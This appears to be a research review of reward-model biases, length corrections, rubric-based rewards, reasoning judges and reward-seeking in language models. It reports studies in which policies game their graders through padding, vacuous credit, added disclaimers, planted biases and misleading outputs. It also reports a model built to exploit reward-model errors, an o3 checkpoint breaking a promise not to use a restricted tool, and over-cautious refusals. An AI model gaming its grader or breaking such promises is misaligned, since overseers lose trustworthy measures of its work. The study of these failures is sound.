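The strongest penalty shortened answers by about a sixth compared with training without a penalty. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not drop, but on TriviaQA the model was right much less often and reported slightly higher confidence. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both changes. The measure of sycophancy, in the last row, didn't change significantly. The model gave up most of its correct answers under pressure even before training, which left little room for sycophancy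 to increase.

Training without a penalty didn't change accuracy or calibration, so preference training alone didn't cause the damage. Rescaling the model's stated confidence could lower the average, but it couldn't restore the lost accuracy or make that confidence a better guide to which answers were right.

The team's explanation draws on the bias towards confident answers. Reward models give hedged answers lower scores, and hedges add words, so a length penalty trains the policy even more strongly to drop them.

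### Is this really substitution?

The proposed mechanism explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 with the strongest penalty. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Dropping "I think" doesn't make a right answer wrong, so something else must have changed too.

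The penalty itself seems to have lowered TriviaQA accuracy, beyond any effect of outweighing the reward model's quality scores. It could have outweighed them, because GRPO compares the four answers in a group and a large penalty can make length determine which one ranks highest. But training on the reward model without a penalty hadn't improved accuracy, so weakening the reward model's influence should have left accuracy near 56%.

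Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the reward model gave the trained policy's more confident answers higher scores. Higher scores would show that the grader's bias was driving the change. They also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the penalised models refused to answer more often, though they think an increase is unlikely.

The penalty may also have overcorrected. The team set it by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, partly because the set-up cut answers off at 256 tokens, so the policy had barely exploited length. The strongest penalty made answers 22 tokens shorter than their original length. At λ = 4, where the average length stayed close to the original, the changes were in the same direction but at or near the threshold of statistical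 significance.

The fall in TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty is credible, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 29% to 52% with that penalty and from 53% to 58% without any penalty, so the two don't overlap. There were only four runs, and their results probably differed a good deal.

Whether the result counts as substitution depends on which features the team tracked. If they had measured accuracy on TriviaQA but not confidence, the same runs would have counted as overcorrection. The substitution label also assumes that stated confidence is a spurious feature. Before training, a right answer had a 71% chance of being stated with higher confidence than a wrong one, so confidence contained information about accuracy. Under the paper's strict definition, a shift in an informative feature doesn't count as substitution.

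Whatever the right label is, the penalty, a common remedy for length bias, made a model give about a quarter fewer correct trivia answers, and an ordinary multiple-choice test did not detect the loss. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model, one set of prompts and one form of penalty, so it can't show how often this happens.

An independent audit cited by Lamparth and colleagues gives better evidence that this reward model had other biases to exploit. In the audit, Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy tested 17 features by rewriting answers without changing their length. They found 10 features that the reward model favoured and a strong LLM judge disfavoured. These 10 included invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official, and triple spaces between words.

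### Earlier cases under other names

Several earlier studies reported similar results without treating them as one phenomenon. The closest is by Yuchun Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of length penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. The remaining problem was over-cautious refusals, which a length penalty doesn't discourage. They showed this with examples but didn't compare the refusal rate with an unpenalised policy's, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

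George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Daniel Murfet tried to improve a reward model's results on a benchmark that varies style by changing how much weight each comparison had in training. Accuracy on one set of safety questions fell by 44 percentage points. They traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Their method had given those pairs less weight, so the reward model learned to prefer short refusals of harmless requests. They didn't use this reward model to train a language model.

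The OffsetBias reward model is a milder example, as it came to favour bold text less but lists more. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues found that an image classifier trained to ignore one misleading cue relied more on another, a problem they called a "whac-a-mole dilemma".

Other attempts to control length made answers worse. Ryan Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one setting, the win rate of the policy's summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%, though most other changes were within the margin of error. Yuyan Bu and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training. GPT-4o judged them the winner in 25% of comparisons and the loser in 45%. Neither team tracked other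 biases, so these could be cases of overcorrection or substitution.

Bu's team did better with a reward model that learned how much length should count for each prompt. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the policy trained with it won 37% and lost 28% against an uncorrected policy, and its answers averaged 228 tokens instead of 261. This fits the view that length is partly informative, since the method still rewards length when a request calls for a long answer. The result comes from only one run, but it suggests that the form of the correction matters and that controlling length doesn't inevitably lead the model to substitute another bias.

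### What a fixed test cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success from success with side effects, harmful substitution or overcorrection. This holds for accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of them, and it would hold even if the test used every answer's true quality.

The proof resembles the earlier example. It uses one grader, one correction and one set of test answers, but four different starting models. Length is correlated with confidence in only two of the models, and the correlation between length and quality also varies. These differences determine how optimisation moves each feature, so the same correction produces four different outcomes. Every score on the test answers is the same in all four cases, because the answers are the same.

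This proves only that such cases exist, not that fixed tests are useless in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' results under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. A reward model that does well on a fixed test is therefore more likely to produce a good policy than one that does badly, but its score doesn't guarantee what a particular policy will do.

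The proof also needs test answers that differ from what the starting model would write. If the developer instead samples them from the starting model and knows β, they can estimate the optimised policy's behaviour by multiplying each answer's weight by e^(score/β). This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, as strong optimisation does, because few or none of them will be in the sample.

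Ranking tests also don't detect changes in how far apart the scores are. If a correction halves every gap between scores, accuracy on comparisons stays the same, but training behaves as if the developer had doubled the drift penalty. The policy may then exploit every bias less, and the developer could mistake the effect of weaker optimisation for the removal of a bias.

A second theorem shows that a developer could always identify the outcome by training policies on the original and corrected rewards, then measuring the change in true quality and in every spurious feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by these changes. Developers can still use it to decide what to measure, and the paper turns it into a reporting checklist. But they can't observe true quality directly for most open-ended requests, and nobody has a complete list of spurious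 features.

### Two published remedies under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the two length corrections described earlier. Fein and colleagues remove a direction, and Zeyu Huang and colleagues subtract a trend. Subtracting the trend works on pooled data but not among answers to the same prompt.

Such corrections can have unpredictable effects on individual reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval instructions, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. The length-adjusted win rates compare each reward model's picks after correction with its picks before, so 50% means no change.

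| Reward model | Correlation with length, uncorrected | After direction removal | After trend removal | Win rate, direction removal | Win rate, trend removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
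| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Subtracting the trend changed all three Skywork models' mild preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones, and it strengthened the AllenAI model's preference for short answers. But on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, where the four newer models had shown almost no preference about length, it made them favour longer solutions. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

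Less length bias didn't always mean better answers. Removing the direction brought the AllenAI model's correlation with length close to zero, but its picks got clearly worse. Its preference for short answers may have helped it choose good ones, or the correction may have strengthened another bias. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest bias in the table after trend removal, but its picks improved slightly. The re-test can't show whether another bias replaced length bias, because Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or formatting in the chosen answers.

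The comparison between the two methods also needs some caution, because Lamparth and Fein are authors of both papers and so helped develop the method that did better. They ran Huang's method at a standard setting, whereas its inventors had tuned it for each reward model. In Huang's own experiments, training on corrected rewards raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 percentage points.

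### Thirty remedies

A survey of 30 published works on reducing reward biases found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. Lamparth and colleagues sorted them into three groups:

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| The optimised policy improved, but the work did not report the full set of other biases | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the effect on the policy's quality | 13 |

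For two of the five works where quality fell, the evidence comes from the re-test above, not the original papers. Of the twelve with improvements, three measured the length of the policy's answers. One of these, by Pragya Srivastava and colleagues, also measured refusals and found that refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. None of the 30 works measured the confidence of the optimised policy's answers.

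These counts shouldn't be read as 30 failures, because some of the twelve reported large gains. For example, a method by Tianqi Liu and colleagues shortened answers and raised the length-controlled win rate from 33% to 52%. Even if another bias grew at the same time, the model may still be better. The survey's requirement of a complete list of side effects is reasonable for a claim that a bias is gone, but a developer choosing between two graders might accept a partial one.

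The bigger worry is that the measure of quality may not detect a loss in quality, as happened with MMLU in the training experiment. For example, an LLM judge that gives higher scores to confident answers could rate a policy as improving when it is becoming more overconfident.

### Siding with the user takes fewer words

A length penalty could also affect sycophancy, because replies that side with the user tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues reanalysed 14,375 replies by eight models from the Reddit test by Cheng and colleagues. Other users had found each poster at fault, and an LLM judge had marked whether each reply endorsed the poster. When Lamparth and colleagues controlled for the model and the post, endorsing replies were 124.5 characters shorter on average, or roughly 20 words (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0 characters).

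One plausible reason is that disagreement needs an explanation. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and leaving it out makes a reply shorter.

The link disappears with another measure of sycophancy. The researchers who collected the data had also asked each model, in a separate query, for a simple verdict on whether the poster was in the wrong. Replies were 15 characters shorter when the verdict favoured the poster, but this difference was not reliable, with an interval from 30.3 characters shorter to 0.3 longer. The two measures agreed on only 72% of replies. The endorsement mark is more relevant here because it describes the text whose length the team measured.

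In an earlier abstract, Lamparth and colleagues said that the link reverses direction when human and LLM judges disagree. They no longer make this claim in the revised paper, where they point out that neither measure is a human judgement of the replies.

A rough calculation suggests the link could matter in training. At about four characters per token, 124.5 characters are about 31 tokens, which would be worth 2.5 points under the experiment's strongest penalty. A policy trained on requests for personal advice could earn those points by siding with the user. The experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, but it measured whether the model abandoned correct facts when the user objected, not whether it approved of the user's conduct.

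The link may not hold for other kinds of flattery. Mohammad Beigi and colleagues found that training a policy to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity also increased the other. In that case, a length penalty might reduce sycophancy. The Reddit result is also only a correlation, since nobody in that study changed the length of the replies to see whether endorsement changed.

### Would it help to remove several biases at once?

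If correcting one bias shifts pressure to another, one response is to correct them all together. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for targeting a single kind of bias or only simple linear correlations, and proposes a method for more complex and varied biases. In their survey, Lamparth and colleagues list it among the studies with inconclusive evidence, because the reported gains could come from better general performance rather than less bias.

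In the worked example, removing the weights on both length and confidence stops the substitution, and confidence stays at its starting level. But this is an overcorrection if the starting model's longer answers were better. The reward for length had favoured those answers, so without it quality still ends up 0.3 lower than with the original grader.

A joint correction also covers only the biases that the developer has listed. Few developers would have thought to include triple spaces between words.

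## Do checklists and reasoning judges stop the exploits?

A developer can list what a good answer should contain and reward only that, instead of listing the features a grader should ignore. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* gives three reasons for the move from reward models to rubrics. People can read a rubric and see why an answer scored well, they can add criteria or change the weights, and a model can revise the rubric as the policy improves. Judges that reason before scoring are appealing because they do better on fixed tests.

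The usual rubric reward is a weighted share:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a parent asks about a six-week-old baby with a fever. The rubric gives 3 points for telling the parent to get medical care at once, and 1 point each for mentioning fluids, light clothing, how to take a temperature and the danger of aspirin. A two-sentence answer that only tells the parent to get medical care at once scores 3/7, or 0.43. A page that covers all five items scores 1. A page that covers the four minor items but omits the advice to get medical care scores 4/7, or 0.57, which is higher than the short answer that gave that advice.

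Longer answers win in this example even though the judge has no preference for length. Extra sentences can meet more criteria, and they lower the score only if a criterion forbids something in them.

### Credit that stronger judges refuse

A judge can also misapply the rubric, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which played no part in the training, marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

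On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. The strong verifier agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the verifier had begun to mark as met since the previous check. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

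| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its improvement.

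The rise in these shares is better evidence of exploitation than their level, because ordinary marking errors would produce some false credit even if the policy had learned nothing about the verifier. Some of the 15% to 21% may also be the panel's mistakes, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that the strong verifier matched medical and scientific experts about as well as the panel members did.

The team sorted 53,447 of these false credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier inferred something that the answer never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of the specific claim. The strong verifier gave about a seventh as many false credits as the weak one, but the causes occurred in nearly the same proportions.

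*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar error called "vacuous credit", in which a judge marks a criterion as met because of a generic statement that omits the required information. The generic answer then scores as high as the specific one, and if this happens often enough, training can reinforce the generic wording. Marking errors can therefore bring back the preference for vague answers that reward models showed, even when the judge uses a rubric.

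### A higher score for a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem, which better marking doesn't solve. They had the panel of three judges compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

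The judges without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics may explain this, because 90.2% of their weight went to criteria that reward simply including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content had only 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

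The model improved most on criteria asking for a safety disclaimer. It met 25.6% of them before training and 60.4% afterwards, yet the judges without a rubric rated its answers slightly less safe than before. A model can easily add advice to consult a doctor to any medical answer, whether or not it helps the person asking.

Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between presence criteria and worse answers as a correlation, not a proven cause. The 78.4% also depends on how they instructed the judges. They told the judges to rate conciseness separately and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Judges with other instructions might have penalized the extra length less.

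*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) made a similar comparison in four domains, with two judges who saw no rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. Both preferred the rubric-trained model in writing and, less clearly, in dialogue. In science, one judge chose the untrained model 1% of the time and the other 90%. The evidence that rubric training can make answers worse is therefore good for medicine but doesn't extend to every kind of request.

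### Missing penalties and easy points

Adding penalties to the rubrics helped little in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used the same small model and medical rubrics from the same collection. After ordinary rubric training, the model's answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters and won only 3.1% of comparisons with the original model's answers. The team then added two criteria to every rubric, requiring all the content to be necessary and correct. The win rate rose only to 4.3%, probably because rubrics in this collection average about 26 criteria, so a model can fail two and lose little of its score.

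A different formula worked much better. Ryu and colleagues point out that the usual reward measures only recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. They combine it with precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct:

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer that meets 80% of the criteria but has only 20% useful sentences scores 0.32, while an answer with 60% on both measures scores 0.60. To decide which sentences are necessary, the method splits one point per criterion among all the sentences that address it, so each sentence receives a smaller share when the answer repeats itself.

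With this reward, the model beat the original in 68.0% of comparisons. Its answers averaged 3,533 characters and still met 32.5% of the criteria, compared with 35.7% after ordinary training. The judge's instructions, which were the same as in the study by Mahmoud's team, resemble the new reward. But with a different prompt, the win rate was even higher, at 84.8%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up the points. In a weighted sum, points from easy criteria can make up for missing an important one, as they did in the fever example. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether an answer gets the key decision right.

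One test message said only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires a referral that doesn't get lost in the text.

The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

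They then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training reward | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group counting only if every criterion in it holds | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 36.7 |

Shortening the answers hardly helped, so length seems to be more a symptom than the cause here. Changing how the criteria were combined, without changing their wording, recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, which is good evidence that the weighted sum is part of the problem. But most of the loss remained, and grouping the criteria recovered little by itself on science tasks. On writing tasks, the ordinary weighted sum caused no such loss, and the researchers say they don't yet know why.

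The two explanations can both be true. When a rubric doesn't penalize padding, a response can add material without losing points, and a weighted sum lets the points gained from that material outweigh those lost for a missing decision.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons through an answer before scoring it should be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this by treating the verdicts of one "gold" judge as the truth. The gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud's team also used as its strong verifier. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three small policies against the smaller judges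 and had the gold judge grade the results.

Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended up reward hacking, usually getting the maximum score from that judge. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Rubrics written by the gold judge didn't prevent it either, even though they improved the smaller judge's agreement with the gold judge.

Policies trained against reasoning judges earned higher and higher gold scores, but only when the judges had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning and reasoned at length. Judges that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning led to the usual reward hacking. The successful judges wrote about 980 tokens per verdict on average, and judges that wrote only 43 gave much worse results.

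The judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the best reasoning judge scored 89.3. A judge with a rubric but no reasoning scored 89.7, yet the policies trained against it still hacked the reward.

The researchers found that the high gold scores came from outputs that misled the gold judge and other LLM judges, not from good answers. The smaller judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards. The experiment shows that reasoning can keep a small judge in agreement with a larger one during training, but not that either still measures quality at the end. The gold judge had agreed with Mahmoud's panel on 92% of criteria, but this was measured only on ordinary answers that no policy had optimised against it.

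### Changing the rubric at every step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests making the target less predictable by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step and calculating the usual weighted share from the remaining criteria. All the answers to one prompt are scored on the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another.

Many rubrics contain stock criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy with the same template every time. When half the criteria are missing at each step, the template gains nothing from a given stock criterion about half the time. An answer that is better in many ways still scores higher, whichever criteria are missing.

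In the team's simplified model, dropping half the criteria halves an answer's average lead over its group, but GRPO cancels the halving when it divides by the standard deviation. Dropout therefore adds noise without changing which answers the reward favours on average, and the noise is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. The team offers this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation of the results.

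GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold judge, applying rubrics from two other benchmarks. These are the gold scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark and measure | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine), best score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench-Hard, average late in training | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science), best score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
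| ResearchQA, average late in training | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were missing, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, the best scores were almost the same with and without dropout, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from it. To know when to stop, the developer would need a more trustworthy grader or some other warning sign.

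The training reward hardly changed, which suggests that dropout wasn't simply slowing the policy's learning. In medicine, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria did at least as well as dropping none, while dropping 60% did slightly worse. The method worked better when it dropped similar criteria together. Otherwise, a near-copy of the dropped criterion often remained and kept rewarding the same template.

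Yang and colleagues tested dropout only with a weak training judge. In the study by Mahmoud's team, replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger verifier largely prevented the late decline on HealthBench, so dropout may be most useful to developers who can't afford a better judge. The gold judge also scores against a rubric, so it can catch undeserved credit but may miss padding that no criterion penalises.

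### Which biases come back

Length bias returns under a rubric because longer answers cover more criteria. Judges' direct preference for longer text seems much weaker, at least when they also have a model answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive judges mark answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but Lin attributes this to their content and found no sign that the judges favoured length itself.

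The official answer mattered most. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer as well, the judges' reliability fell from 0.89 to 0.63 (at 1, the choice of judge would make no difference), and scores rose by 7% of full marks. Most requests to a chatbot have no official answer, and Lin didn't train a policy against these judges. Lin also found no sign that judges favoured their own model family, although the rubric study described earlier found that judges passed their own failed work too readily.

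Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. With the rubrics in *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer shrank from 683 to 364 tokens, though the paper warns that a policy can also exploit a rubric by giving short answers. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from exam design to estimate how difficult each criterion is. Its median answers were 11% to 48% shorter than those from ordinary rubric training, depending on the policy. The growth in length therefore comes from particular rubrics and formulas, which developers can change.

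Models learn whatever level of caution the rubric rewards. The medical rubrics rewarded disclaimers, and the model learned to add them. The rubrics for Kimi K2 instead banned disclaimers and hedges. In both cases the bias is in the written criteria, where people can at least see it and argue about it.

Models can still exploit formatting by making their answers look organised. In the study by Yang and colleagues, answers from late in training without dropout consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

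The evidence on flattery and self-praise is thinner. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier reports of both in rubric-trained models. They also planted biases themselves, adding 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, which was either particular words, a blessing for the user, praise of the answer itself or a specific format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In the other two, it probably produced the feature too rarely by chance to learn the exploit. A rubric therefore doesn't protect training from a biased judge, but the experiment can't show how common such judges are, and it didn't test whether rubric-trained models agree with users' false beliefs.

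The policies found a planted bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in successful answers. This may help explain why answers so readily grow long again under rubrics that mostly reward including particular content, since a longer answer has more chances to include it.

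## Do models learn a list of tricks or the grader's taste?

A trained policy often exploits several biases at once, for example by writing long answers full of headers and disclaimers. It may have learned each habit separately, using lists because lists scored well and compliments because compliments scored well. In that case, a developer who stops rewarding lists can expect them to fade. Alternatively, the policy may have learned a general tendency to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward. It would then drop the lists once it learned that they no longer scored well, but it would keep exploiting every other grader error it had learned about.

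*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the general tendency reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model counts as acting on a belief about the grader if new information about the grader changes what the model does.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A well-known game-playing program steered its boat in circles because that earned points. This was reward hacking, but the program had no concept of a reward, so it wasn't seeking one. A model that avoids faking its test results because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without hacking anything.

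### A model built to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a language model can learn a general tendency to exploit its grader's biases. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated blog posts, company memos and paper abstracts that described these errors.

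At this stage the model had learned about the errors but exploited them barely more than before. The team then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning. The reward came from a simulated reward model that actually had those 47 biases but not the other five. The team also removed every example answer in which one of the five could have applied.

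After this training, the model exploited the five held-out errors much more often too. One was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself.

A second test used errors that the model had never read about in training. One of several news articles in the prompt reported that reward models favour code blocks even where they serve no purpose. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block. To check whether the model would follow any preference it read about, the team also tried articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers. Before the model was trained to exploit the 47 errors, it followed the preferences in both kinds of article about equally. During that training, it became more likely to follow the ones attributed to reward models.

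When the team skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training, the model showed much less of this behaviour. If it had only learned a broad habit of adding odd extras, it would have added them without the documents too.

Marks and colleagues built this model on purpose, by describing the errors to it in plain words and then rewarding it for exploiting nearly all of them. The experiment therefore shows that reward-seeking is possible, but not how often it develops in ordinary training. Current models probably know some of their graders' real errors, because ordinary training text includes research on length bias and sycophancy. But in this experiment, knowing about the errors had little effect until the team also rewarded the model for exploiting them.

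The result also depends on the training method. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. Models trained with DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers exploited the held-out errors, but models trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not.

The team also found a single internal feature that was active when the model exploited different errors, for example by quoting a country's population, recommending films or urging people to vote. The feature was also active on the documents about reward models, which suggests that one mechanism lay behind many of the exploits. But in the original Llama model, the same feature is active mostly on technical and scientific text, so it may partly reflect something else.

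### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking in a model that nobody had trained to show it. They changed the model's beliefs about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

Telling the model what its grader rewards doesn't work well, because capable models may suspect they are being tested. GPT-5.5 once recognised the set-up as a test and wrote its code the way users supposedly wanted. The researchers therefore trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, since the model might otherwise just imitate that behaviour.

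Teaching a model only one belief about its grader gives an ambiguous result. Suppose a model learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users want list comprehensions too. In early trials, models did draw such conclusions about users.

To separate these explanations, the team trains two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learns the reverse. Then:

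grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − rate when the grader rewards loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that favoured users would have a negative gap, and a model with a fixed habit would have a gap of zero. The team repeated the comparison, replacing users with OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, with an invented European law that a model has little reason to follow.

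The measure worked on models whose leanings the researchers already knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, adds a test on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

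The main experiment used checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone. The strength of the trend varied from test to test.

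The team then tried a more serious conflict, in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but can't finish the task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the two are reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
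|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the difference between the two gaps. Separate habits can't easily explain the late checkpoint's behaviour either, because its two copies had learned the same habits from the same reinforcement learning and only the documents differed.

The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it saw any documents as it did after the first set, so we can't conclude that the first set taught it to break them. Its behavior changed much more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. One possible reason is that it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model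 more honest, whatever the grader supposedly rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They note that a model might follow simple rules for satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its training. Their results concern code style and honesty, so we can't use them to determine whether o3's long answers or compliments come from beliefs about a grader.

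The effect may also not occur in all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the method may work less well on that model.

### Why varied training might favour the general strategy

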